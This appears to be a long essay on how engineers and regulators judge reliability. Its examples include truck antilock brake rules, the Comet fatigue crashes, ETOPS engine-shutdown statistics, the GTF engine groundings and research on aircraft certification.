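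| Brake timing, equipment rules and laboratory brake tests | Still in force |

The evidence that the antilock systems were dangerous was less direct than the evidence that they failed. Ely relied on engineers' opinions and reports of trucks pulling to one side or jackknifing, and had no comparison of crash rates. The evidence was also old by the time he ruled. The last field survey he cited dated from March 1976, and the court heard arguments that July. By then NHTSA had extended the stopping distance to 293 feet. The agency later said this distance did not require such aggressive front brakes.

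### After the ruling

The decision did not forbid antilock, and operators could still order it. NHTSA disagreed that antilock could make trucks less safe, but it confirmed in a letter to a trailer company that dealers and repair shops could lawfully disconnect systems already fitted (Levin, 1978, *FMVSS Interpretation*). American makers largely stopped producing antilock systems. One supplier, AC Sparkplug, went from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 in 1984.

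Truck makers could still face lawsuits for leaving out antilock brakes. Days and Hunger's brief concerns two crashes, one fatal, in which the victims' side argued that a tractor without antilock brakes was defectively designed. The makers replied that federal law barred such claims. The government sided with the victims, pointing out that no federal standard on stopping distance or stability had applied to trucks since 1979.

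Meanwhile, European makers kept developing the technology. They shielded the wiring and made the electronics better at rejecting false signals. When NHTSA studied European fleets in 1987, it estimated that one or two components failed per 1,000 vehicles per month. This rate was less than a twentieth of that implied by the American trailer survey of 1976, although the two surveys counted failures differently. The European operators also reported no radio interference. From October 1991, European countries that adopted the international braking rules required antilock brakes on new types of the heaviest trucks, trailers and long-distance buses.

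### The fleet trials

Between 1988 and 1993 NHTSA collected the kind of evidence the court had asked for. It followed 200 tractors and 50 trailers with antilock brakes in normal use by trucking companies, along with similar vehicles without them. Five suppliers each provided the systems for 40 tractors. Researchers collected maintenance records, fitted recorders, checked the systems at least monthly and interviewed drivers and mechanics.

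| | Tractors | Trailers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with antilock | 200 | 50 |
| Comparison vehicles without it | 88 | 35 |
| Distance covered with antilock | 39.8 million miles | 4.0 million miles |
| Antilock maintenance incidents | 421 | 44 |
| Incidents needing repair or replacement | 100 | 15 |
| Intermittent or false warnings | 290 | 15 |
| Antilock faults that reduced braking | 1 | 0 |

These figures exclude installation faults, which were common. For example, installers put the valves where they interfered with the driveshaft on 12 tractors and wired the warning lamp wrongly on 23 others.

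False alarms were the most frequent problem in service. Mechanics typically found nothing wrong and reset the system, and two tractors alone had 66 of these warnings. But all antilock maintenance on the tractors cost only about a twentieth of a cent per mile, compared with about $1.40 to $1.50 per mile to run a truck at the time.

Nineteen major antilock components failed on the tractors. NHTSA presents this as consistent with European experience, from which it had expected between 4 and 20 failures. Multiplying the European rates by 200 tractors and 24 months gives only 5 to 10, so the American systems probably failed about twice as often as the higher European rate. They were still far more reliable than the systems of the 1970s.

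The single dangerous failure is stronger evidence. A defective valve weakened the brakes on two of a vehicle's five axles, but the driver still stopped safely. By the method used earlier for one failure in a test, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one such failure per 8.4 million miles. The test tractors each drove about 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 100,000 such tractors could have had up to 1,200 of these failures a year without contradicting the trial. However, ordinary brakes had faults too, and mechanics repaired or replaced the tractors' other brake parts 580 times during the trial.

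The ATA, whose members would have to buy and maintain the systems, argued that the trial made antilock brakes look better than they were. One member company had recorded 6 to 13 times as many repairs. UPS reported that 40% of a sample of its new vehicles arrived with warning lights already on. NHTSA replied that the companies might be counting minor adjustments as repairs, and that UPS had not explained what caused the warnings. These objections were fair but did not show that the companies' figures were wrong.

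A follow-up survey supported both sides, showing that antilock systems could be reliable, but only if their owners maintained them. In 13 fleets that kept maintaining the test tractors' systems, 97% of the tractors had working antilock, compared with a third in three fleets that had stopped.

### The 1995 rule

Congress ordered a new rulemaking on truck brakes in 1991 and told the Department of Transportation to examine antilock brakes. NHTSA published its final rule in March 1995. New tractors needed antilock brakes from March 1997, trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses from March 1998, and heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes from March 1999.

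The agency avoided several problems of the earlier standard. It required antilock directly and tested tractors by having a driver brake hard on a slippery curve. It defined test surfaces by the peak friction of a rolling tyre, which it considered a better match for a stop without locked wheels. NHTSA's companion notice, *Stopping Distance Requirements for Vehicles Equipped With Air Brake Systems* (1995), set separate distances for different vehicles, such as 335 feet for an empty tractor without a trailer. Makers would not need aggressive brakes to meet these distances, so a truck whose antilock failed would behave like an ordinary truck.

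The rule also required tractors to reveal hidden faults. They had to have separate warning lamps for their own antilock systems and the trailer's, and the system had to remember a fault after the driver switched off the engine. The ATA had asked for a switch to turn off the lamp, which drivers found distracting at night. The agency refused because a driver who turned it off might leave a fault unrepaired. FreightWaves' *PACCAR recalls 12 years of trucks for warning light failures* reports a later recall of 455,458 trucks on which one blown fuse could keep the antilock or stability-control lamp from lighting.

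### How many crashes antilock prevented

In 1995 NHTSA forecast that antilock brakes on all heavy vehicles would prevent 320 to 506 deaths a year, or 7% to 12% of the roughly 4,400 deaths in heavy-vehicle crashes in 1992. The tractors in the trials had only 14 crashes, too few to test the forecast.

In 2010 the agency published a study of real crashes, comparing tractors built before and after the rule. As a control group, the researchers used crashes that antilock should not affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit the truck from behind. They then compared how often the newer and older tractors had other kinds of crash, relative to that group. According to the summary in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011), antilock on the tractor reduced all police-reported crashes by about 3%. Fatal crashes fell by 2%, which was not statistically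 significant. Jackknifing fell much more, by 65% to 76% in Florida.

William Trescott, a Texan, cited the study in a petition asking the agency to repeal the standard, give drivers an off switch, or have antilock turn itself off above 55 mph. He pointed out that the study showed no significant reduction in fatal crashes. On rural interstate highways, tractors with antilock had 30% more fatal crashes in which the truck hit another vehicle from behind. He suggested that antilock let companies keep bad drivers they would otherwise have fired for jackknifing.

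NHTSA rejected the petition in September 2011. Trescott had used figures that did not adjust for road type and lighting. After those adjustments, the nationwide increase in fatal rear-end crashes was 10% and not statistically significant. Neither side had data on whether companies were keeping worse drivers. But the agency admitted it could not explain the increase.

Trescott was right that the study had not proved a reduction in deaths. The study's best estimate was also well below the 1995 forecast, though that forecast included buses and smaller trucks. His proposal to switch off antilock systems had much less support, because that would bring back the jackknifing they clearly prevented. The study may also have underestimated the benefit. The researchers used a tractor's model year to decide whether it had antilock, so they counted broken systems as working and missed any that owners had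 bought before the rule.

### Why it took 19 years

Unreliability is the best-documented reason for the halt in 1978, because it was the basis of the court's decision, but it does not explain the whole delay. European fleets were reporting low failure rates by 1987, and the American tractor trial ended in 1991, six years before the new rule took effect.

Cost probably kept operators from buying antilock brakes voluntarily. In the 1970s they added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck, and most of the people they might save were in other vehicles. In 1992, crashes of trucks with trailers killed 387 truck occupants and 2,452 people in other vehicles. Bad experience with the early systems cannot be the only reason for low demand, since only about 5% of trucks in Western Europe had antilock brakes in 1987.

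Industry opposition mattered in the 1970s, when truck makers and operators brought the lawsuit, but it had weakened greatly by the 1990s. No vehicle or brake maker opposed the 1995 rule outright, and six of the seven major American truck makers had already announced that antilock brakes would be standard on at least some models. The ATA supported antilock in principle but wanted to wait until the end of 1999 for tractors and 2001 for trailers. The makers' change of mind suggests that their earlier complaints were at least partly about real defects.

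Legal procedure made the delay longer. The court wanted data from trucks in use, but its decision ended most of the sales that would have produced such data. NHTSA had to organise its own trial, which began ten years after the ruling. In its published account, NHTSA mentions research in the intervening years but does not explain why the trial started so late. After Congress acted in 1991, the agency took more than three years to write the rule and gave tractor makers another two to comply.

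## Airline service records: the Comet, twin-engine ocean flights and the geared turbofan

NHTSA had to organise a special trial to learn how often antilock brakes failed. Airlines collect such data routinely, because they log every flight and report engine shutdowns. Regulators have used these failure rates to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly. However, a good service record is only weak evidence against a fault that has not yet had time to cause a failure, as the history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, shows.

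### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers for the airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50% greater than usual. On each flight, the cabin's metal skin stretched during the climb and relaxed during the descent. Metal that goes through this many times can crack under a load it would easily bear once, a process engineers call fatigue.

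De Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, believed a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, after new research had raised doubts, de Havilland pressurised one section repeatedly until it cracked at a window corner after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample. But the section had already been taken above the working pressure about 30 times, sometimes far above it. Engineers now generally think these overloads made it last longer than an ordinary cabin, because they stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points and left it compressed when the pressure was released.

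On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet flights. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes what followed. A committee from the airline, the maker and the Board considered fire the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue in the wing, but saw no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland's designers thought that testing the cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles had ruled out fatigue there. BOAC made a long list of modifications and resumed flights on 23 March, with the cause still unknown. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples, at about the same height and about as long after take-off as the first. BOAC grounded the fleet, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate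 of airworthiness.

By then the fleet had flown almost 25,000 hours. That total was a poor guide to the danger, because the risk of fatigue failure is close to zero in a new cabin and grows with every flight. Thousands of hours on young aircraft are therefore almost no evidence that older ones are safe. The number of pressurised flights each aircraft had made was a better guide. G-ALYP had made 1,290 and G-ALYY only 900.

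### The water-tank test

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, put another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled the tank and the cabin with water. Pumps raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, while machinery bent the wings as gusts would. A cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without much violence, and investigators can see where the break began.

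G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. It failed in the test after the equivalent of another 1,830, or 3,060 in all. The head of the Establishment's structures department estimated that this equalled about 2,500 real flights, because the test left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing.

The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer was not fully convinced, because if 3,000 flights was a typical life, it seemed improbable that two aircraft would fail at about 1,000. The Establishment replied that the fatigue lives of supposedly identical structures vary by at least nine to one when the stress is high, and that these three failures differed by little more than three to one. The wreckage was stronger evidence, because experts found signs of fatigue in a piece of G-ALYP's roof that an Italian fishing boat had recovered. Much less was known about the Naples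 aircraft, and the Establishment said only that the same explanation appeared to fit.

### Were square windows to blame?

The Comet's passenger windows had rounded corners, though popular accounts often say that it crashed because they were square. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives their size as 16.6 by 14 inches, with a corner radius of 3 inches. The first break in G-ALYP was in the roof, beside one of two openings for radio aerials, and the court thought it had probably started at a bolt hole near the corner of the opening. The aircraft tested in the tank first failed at an escape hatch.

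The popular story is partly right, because the shape of the openings did matter. The court found that the fundamental cause was high stress around the corners of windows and other openings, and that bolt holes and similar details raised this stress further. Atkinson and his colleagues later tested a third Comet, G-ALYR, and found fatigue cracks at 16 corners, all of which started at rivet holes. The general stress at the outer row of rivets was only about half that at the edge of the opening, but a hole could roughly triple it. Rounder windows did not remove this problem. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* has photographs of a later model with rounded windows, which also cracked at its rivet holes in tests.

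Better inspection would probably not have saved the two aircraft. Although the testers of G-ALYR had stripped off the paint and knew where to look, cracks were typically a quarter of an inch long when they first saw them, and that part of the skin had already used about 90% of its life. A crack then grew by roughly an inch in 500 cycles, until it was ready to tear open at about 6.5 inches, or in some places only 3. Cracks in G-ALYU, whose test included wing loads, grew two to six times as fast. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that simplified tests tend to overstate how long an aircraft will last.

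The redesigned Comet 4 entered service on 4 October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. The American Boeing 707 began flying the Atlantic later the same month. De Havilland sold fewer than 80 Comet 4s, while Boeing built more than 800 707s. De Havilland lost its lead because of the delay, but the delay can't explain the whole difference in sales. The 707 carried roughly twice as many passengers, so it might have taken much of the market from the Comet even without the delay.

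### From 60 minutes to 180

Engines fail far more often than cabins do, so airlines can measure their failure rate. For many years, however, American rules took little account of improvements in engine reliability. A rule from 1953, when most airliners had piston engines, kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The limit reflected the reliability of engines at the time, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). Jet engines proved much more reliable, but twins still could not fly direct routes across most oceans, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines.

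The FAA relaxed the limit in steps. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985 it allowed 120 minutes, which opened the North Atlantic, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Flights beyond the old limit became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when airports within 180 minutes were unavailable. In 2007 it introduced a 240-minute approval and removed the fixed limit in some regions. The Airbus A350 later received approval for 370 minutes.

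For each main step, the FAA required a lower rate of in-flight shutdowns across all aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine. The last column of this table is calculated for an eight-hour crossing, as explained below.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Average time between shutdowns of one engine | Chance of losing both engines independently |
|---|---|---|---|
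| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 52 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 156 million |

In the 180-minute case, two engines run for eight hours each, so the chance that one of them shuts down is 2 × 8 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. That is about one crossing in 3,100. The other engine then has to run for up to three hours, and its chance of failing in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.0000000192, or one double failure in 52 million crossings. At 1,000 crossings a day, that would be one double failure about every 140 years. This estimate of the risk is too high in one respect, because an aircraft is less than three hours from an airport for most of the flight.

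In this calculation, the risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate. The FAA could therefore allow longer diversions and still reduce the risk, as long as the engines kept improving.

### How the FAA measured the engines

Before approving a combination of airframe and engine, the FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service experience. At the permitted rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that means about five shutdowns, so few that the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.042, twice the permitted figure. The FAA also required engineers to find the cause of each shutdown and list corrections, which airlines had to make before flying the long routes. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could get 120-minute approval if the corrections would bring the rate down to 0.02.

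Airlines also had to qualify. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute routes. It also had to follow special maintenance rules, such as tracking oil consumption and taking precautions against common-cause failures when mechanics worked on both engines.

This system was workable for several reasons. Airlines flew large numbers of the same engine, so the hours accumulated quickly. Shutdowns were obvious, and airlines had to report them. A twin can land safely on its other engine, so engineers could usually recover the failed one and take it apart. Engineers investigating the wartime V-2 failures seldom had the failed hardware to examine.

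ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell from about 0.02, which the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve, to 0.01 or lower. The FAA attributes much of this improvement to the ETOPS requirements, which forced manufacturers and airlines to correct faults to keep their approval. But engines on larger aircraft also improved, perhaps because they benefited from the same corrections or because engines were getting better anyway.

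### The Boeing 777's early approval

The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with American approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, although no airline had yet flown it. Under the usual procedure it would first have needed 250,000 engine-hours and a year of service with a 120-minute limit. Airlines wanted to use a large, expensive long-range aircraft on long routes from the start.

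In place of the service record, the FAA required Boeing to show that the new aircraft did not repeat the design faults that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier ones. Boeing also had to run demanding ground and flight tests and try out the maintenance procedures for systems whose failure could stop an engine or force a diversion. A reporting system tracked problems during testing so that engineers could correct them before certification, and it remained in use during the early years of service.

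These tests could not measure the shutdown rate directly. A twin-engine test aircraft that flew ten hours a day for a year would accumulate 7,300 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.41 per 1,000 engine-hours, or 20 times the permitted rate. The approval therefore depended on a judgement that engineers understood the causes of past failures and had removed them.

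European regulators initially approved the 777 for only 120 minutes and expected airlines to complete a year of such flights before moving to 180. Their caution had a sound statistical basis, although Boeing and the engine makers had many years of data on similar twins, and the 777 went on to have a very good record. One success does not prove that the method would work for a design with less familiar faults. In its 2007 rule, the FAA made early approval a standard option and applied the shutdown limit to new aircraft once the worldwide fleet had flown 250,000 engine-hours.

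The Joint Aviation Authorities, which represented European regulators, and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also criticized the rule. They wanted the permitted shutdown rate to fall gradually as diversions grew longer, from 0.014 for three hours to 0.01 for ten. The FAA preferred a single limit of 0.01 for all diversions beyond 180 minutes. It argued that at this rate both engines were so unlikely to fail independently that other dangers mattered more.

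### What shutdown rates leave out

A small airline can exceed the limit by bad luck. The FAA gives the example of ten twin-engine planes that each fly ten hours a day, for a total of 73,000 engine-hours a year. One engine shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours for the next 12 months, above the limit of 0.01. Even if their true rate were exactly 0.01, they would have about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown each year. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval because of a high rate alone. It first looks for a common cause or a wider problem in the airline's maintenance.

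More seriously, the calculation leaves out common-cause failures. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed in North America without power because ground staff had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 another glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic after its crew did not recognise how serious a fuel leak was. Both engines depended on the same fuel, so the one-in-52-million figure did not cover either event. The 2007 rule added a requirement for a warning when the remaining fuel falls below what the flight needs.

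A British Airways 777 lost thrust on both engines just before landing at London in January 2008. Albright (2023), a pilot who writes about aviation safety, notes that the 777 had by then been in service for 13 years with an enviable record. Investigators concluded that ice from the fuel had probably blocked the flow to both engines after a long, cold flight. The event would not have counted towards the shutdown rate, because the engines kept turning at low power. The FAA counts a loss of thrust as a shutdown only if the engine stops or the crew turns it off.

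Aircraft also divert for reasons unrelated to engines. The FAA estimates that a fire starts in a cargo or baggage compartment about once in 10 million flight hours. On an eight-hour crossing, that is a chance of one in 1.25 million, about 40 times the calculated chance of losing both engines under the 180-minute standard. Loss of cabin pressure is more common than fire. A Boeing study found that a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route could lose pressure at a point where it lacked the fuel to reach either end of the route at low altitude. The FAA therefore extended some ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

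### The geared turbofan

An airline can run short of working engines even when the shutdown rate is low. The American engine maker Pratt & Whitney introduced its geared turbofan, or GTF, in 2016. A gearbox lets the large fan at the front turn more slowly than the turbine that drives it, which saves fuel. The GTF is one of two engine choices for the Airbus A320neo family and the only engine for the smaller Airbus A220 and Embraer E2.

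In July 2023 Pratt's parent company, RTX, disclosed that contaminated metal powder had gone into some of the engines' discs, the heavy wheels that hold the blades. Contamination can start a crack, and a disc that breaks at full speed can throw fragments through the side of the engine. According to AirInsight's *RTX expects GTF groundings to peak this quarter*, Pratt made the suspect parts between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2021. So the fault had been latent in some engines for years. Mechanics cannot see it from outside, so they have to remove the engine, take it apart and examine the discs with ultrasound.

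Pratt had planned inspections of 1,200 engines, and in September 2023 it added 600 to 700 shop visits over three years. RTX then expected each engine to be off the aircraft for 250 to 300 days, including the wait for a workshop. RTX reported a third-quarter loss of $984 million (Defense Daily, *RTX Bounces Back With Strong Third Quarter*) and estimated the total cost to Pratt and its partners in the engine at $6 billion to $7 billion.

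The length of repairs did more to ground aircraft than the number of defective parts. Suppose an engine flies for three years between shop visits. If each visit takes 300 days, an airline needs about 27 spare engines for every 100 in use. If each visit takes 120 days, it needs about 11. Airlines had bought enough spares for the shorter visits, and when the spares ran out they had to park aircraft.

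Estimates of the number of aircraft parked differ. RTX expected a peak of 350 in early 2024. Airways, an aviation magazine, cites an estimate by the analysts Leeham News of about 650 A320neo-family aircraft at the peak. Part of the difference may come from what each count includes. Aviation Week's *Flight Friday* (2026) warns that data on idle aircraft do not separate engine trouble from routine maintenance or an airline's normal schedule.

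### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Workshops have become faster. Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney PW1000G (GTF)* quotes a Pratt executive saying that a "high proportion" of engines now spend less than 120 days in the shop. This figure excludes the time an engine waits before work starts, so it cannot be compared directly with the original 250 to 300 days. In October 2025 the head of RTX said that repair output was up 20% and that a 30% rise would consistently reduce the number of grounded aircraft (Broderick, *Pratt Cautiously Optimistic On GTF MRO Outlook*). Repair output for the A320neo's version of the engine rose by 26% over the full year, and the number of heavy, complicated repairs rose by 40%, according to the trade magazine AVM (2026). A shortage of parts was still the main cause of delay.

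Pratt's inspection programme was supposed to last about three years from 2023, and hundreds of aircraft were still on the ground in early 2026. Pratt later found more suspect parts and widened the inspections. Aviation Today (2026) expected the wider inspections to keep hundreds of A320neo-family aircraft idle for longer than airlines had planned.

Replacing a contaminated disc is a unit repair, and it does not solve the GTF's other problem, that some of its hottest parts wear out too soon. Pratt's design fix for that is a new version, the GTF Advantage. It sent the first set of these engines to Airbus in May 2026, according to Airways' *Five Takeaways from Pratt's Farnborough Comeback Bid* (2026). Engines already in service will have to wait for an upgrade kit, which is due in 2027, about 11 years after the GTF entered service. Aviation Week's *Pratt Says GTF Upgrade Kit On Track For 2027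 Rollout* (2026) reports that the kit is intended first for harsh environments.

### Whether slow repairs changed what airlines bought

Total orders show little sign that the repairs put buyers off. Airlines ordered more than 1,500 GTFs in 2025, bringing the total to over 13,000, and CAPA's *RTX's Pratt & Whitney GTF™ engines surpass 800 orders and commitments* (2026) reports more than 800 further orders and commitments by July 2026. Pratt delivered 1,055 large commercial engines of all types in 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney's GTF deliveries increased 6% in 2025*, so airlines were ordering GTFs faster than Pratt was delivering them.

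However, orders do not show what airlines would have chosen freely. The A220 and E2 come only with the GTF. A buyer of an A320neo can choose the rival LEAP engine, made by CFM, but it too has needed more maintenance than airlines expected, and switching means training mechanics and buying spares for a second type. Some customers did switch. IndiGo, an Indian airline and one of the GTF's largest users, ordered LEAP engines for 280 aircraft in 2019 after some of its GTFs failed.

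Slow repairs had a clearer effect on the aircraft that airlines already owned or had on order. Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Plans To Clear PW1500G Grounding Issues By Late 2026* (2025) reports that Swiss International Air Lines blamed engine shortages when it grounded its nine A220-100s for at least 18 months. The American airline JetBlue had an average of nine idle aircraft in 2025 because of the GTF and expected about half as many in 2026. New aircraft were also affected because Pratt had to divide its output between spares for 72 airlines and engines for Airbus's assembly lines. The Air Current (2026) reports that three months into 2026, Pratt and Airbus had still not agreed how many engines Airbus would get that year.

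## Fieldwork on aircraft certification: why regulators trust familiar designs

A new airliner has no service record when the FAA decides whether it may carry passengers. To approve it, the FAA has to judge that each critical system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, which no test programme can demonstrate. Yet equipment failure rarely causes the airliners it approves to crash. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, calls this the aviation paradox.

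His explanation belongs to a tradition of fieldwork in which researchers interview engineers, watch them work and read their documents. Such research can uncover reasoning that is missing from official paperwork. For example, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how well the tests predicted performance in war. But interviews cannot measure failure rates, and people may misremember their reasons or make them sound neater than they were.

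### Why tests leave doubt

A test is a good guide only if it resembles real use in every way that affects the result. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing whether a test meets this condition the "problem of relevance". Downer illustrates it with the bird-strike test, in which engineers run a jet engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Each choice depends on a belief about which details matter, and no further test can prove that engineers have identified them all.

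Redundancy calculations have a similar weakness, because engineers may overlook a cause that makes several parts fail together. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so an aircraft that sucks a bird into one engine is more likely to suck one into the other.

For most products these doubts hardly matter. The engineer Walter Vincenti argued that his profession looks for what is useful and does not need certainty, and the historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering but not for critical systems. If engineers overlooked a cause of failure that occurs once in a million hours, nobody would notice in a car radio, but a flight-control system would fail about a thousand times more often than its target allows.

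Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes the problem as a "march of nines". To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate conditions that occur about once in 10,000 hours. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires them to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and reaching one failure in a billion hours takes five such improvements. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment can therefore contain undetectable errors.

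### Judging a new aircraft by its predecessors

Downer's solution to the paradox is that regulators do not really rely on the tests. An army learns how reliable its rifles are by counting past failures and assuming that conditions will stay the same. According to Downer, the FAA does much the same with airliners, although its documents present each approval as the result of tests and calculations. It looks at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, and expects the new aircraft to be about as reliable. This works because of three things:

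- **Service experience.** Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for many hours a day, which brings out rare failures.
- **Design stability.** Makers are reluctant to adopt new shapes, materials or systems until somebody else has used them extensively.
- **Recursive practice.** This is Constant's term for learning from each failure and building the lesson into later designs. Boeing, for instance, collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner.

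Flight experience, accident investigation and stable designs depend on one another. For example, a certain pattern of rivets might crack only in damp, salty air, and only if the factory has made a small error. It may take millions of flights for such a crack to cause an accident. Investigators then have to find the cause, and engineers have to change the pattern. The lesson helps with the next aircraft only if that aircraft also has a riveted metal skin. If the maker has switched to a different kind of shell, the new shell will have weaknesses that nobody has yet discovered.

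A regulator can predict a design's reliability from its service experience and stability alone, even if it is mediocre. The design itself improves through recursive practice.

The FAA also lacks the staff to check a new aircraft independently. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, cite a 1998 National Research Council study which found that a manufacturer might employ 8,000 people to develop and certify a large airliner, and put in several hundred times as many working hours as the FAA had available. The FAA therefore delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's engineers and relies on the manufacturer's past record. It also sets special conditions when a new technology warrants them, as Cosgrove notes in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, so it does not rely on resemblance alone.

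Engineers with experience of certification describe the process in similar terms. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, call many of aviation's standard precautions "cumulative scar tissue". In formal hazard analysis, analysts ask what would happen if each part failed or behaved unexpectedly, and they can answer only from what they know. They did not know that engine tests needed to treat hail and rain separately until a 737 lost power in both engines in a storm. Few appreciated what volcanic ash does to engines until a 747 lost all four in 1982. This account is useful support for Downer because it comes from people who do the work, though it is their judgement and not a measurement.

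Many people died as aviation learned this way. Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* reports 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

### Fly-by-wire and carbon fibre

Downer's main evidence for design stability is that airliners were late to adopt fly-by-wire and composites. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail with computers and electrical signals. Composites are materials such as carbon fibre set in resin. Both save fuel by reducing weight, but airliner makers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Air forces accept more risk in return for better performance, and Downer describes them as an unofficial test programme for airliners.

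Airliner manufacturers were slow to adopt carbon fibre. It went into rocket casings and military aircraft soon after its development in the 1960s, and into minor airliner parts such as rudders and spoilers in the early 1980s. In 1981 one production engineer predicted that aircraft would be more than half composite by the end of the 1990s. Spinardi and Slayton report that no airliner had passed 20% by then. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, was the first airliner with a carbon-fibre fuselage and wings. Composites made up 50% of its structure, compared with 12% of Boeing's previous jet, the 777, according to MIT Technology Review.

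Researchers disagree about whether the move to composites was a cautious step. *Radical innovation in scaling up* (Slayton and Spinardi, 2016) found that many aviation engineers considered it radical. Downer replies that the engineers' opinion shows only how conservative the industry is, since they called composites radical even after decades of military use.

He underestimates how much changed when the parts became larger. Workers cut an aluminium part from metal whose properties engineers already know, but they make a composite at the same time as the part, by laying sheets of fibre and resin in a mould and curing them under heat and pressure. Spinardi and Slayton conclude that a much larger part is in effect a different material. In June 2009, when engineers loaded the wings of a 787 on the ground, fasteners failed to transfer the load properly and layers of carbon fibre separated. Neither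 computer models nor years of experience with military aircraft and airliner rudders had revealed the problem, but the ground test did so before the aircraft carried any passengers.

The US Government Accountability Office sided with the FAA in 2011. It acknowledged that engineers knew less about composites than about metal in airliner structures, but cited expert opinion that their use was "not revolutionary". Stansell (2024), in *The 787 Dreamliner Difference*, an article in a Boeing magazine, reports that after composites had been in service for more than a decade, Boeing's engineers thought they had delivered what was promised. The company was judging its own product, but a decade of flying is better evidence than either side's forecasts.

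The 787 was grounded because of its lithium-ion batteries, two of which caught fire soon after the aircraft entered service. Such batteries had long been common in consumer electronics, where they had also caught fire, but this history of use had not made them safe in an airliner. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the people who designed and approved the battery system did not understand it well enough.

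Slow adoption does not always result from concern about reliability. In the 1980s NASA and General Electric developed the propfan, a jet engine with specially shaped external propeller blades. Studies estimated that it would use 30% to 50% less fuel, and it flew successfully in tests. Engineers considered it a modest improvement on existing propeller engines. Airlines worried about maintenance costs, but also about noise and passengers' dislike of propellers, and falling oil prices made the fuel savings less valuable. General Electric was selling large numbers of a conventional engine, and a senior manager later said that launching the propfan would have meant "killing our own business". Airliners may look alike partly because changing them is expensive; the 787 cost about $16 billion to develop.

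### Concorde

If familiar designs are reliable because they are familiar, a radically new airliner should be less reliable. Downer's test case is Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003. It cruised at 1,354 mph, more than twice as fast as other airliners. Its triangular wing suited that speed but forced it to land with its body pitched up, so the nose had to tilt down for the pilots to see the runway. Air friction at that speed required heat-resistant alloys, and its unusually high cruising altitude placed new demands on the cabin.

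Only 14 Concordes entered service. One crashed on take-off from Paris in July 2000, killing everyone on board. Downer estimates that Concorde made about 50,000 flights, compared with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period, and concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

Both flight counts are doubtful. British Airways has said its Concordes made just under 50,000 flights, and Air France operated half the fleet, so the total was probably much higher. The 737 figure averages about 23,500 flights a day over 27 years, and for most of that time the fleet was far smaller than it is now.

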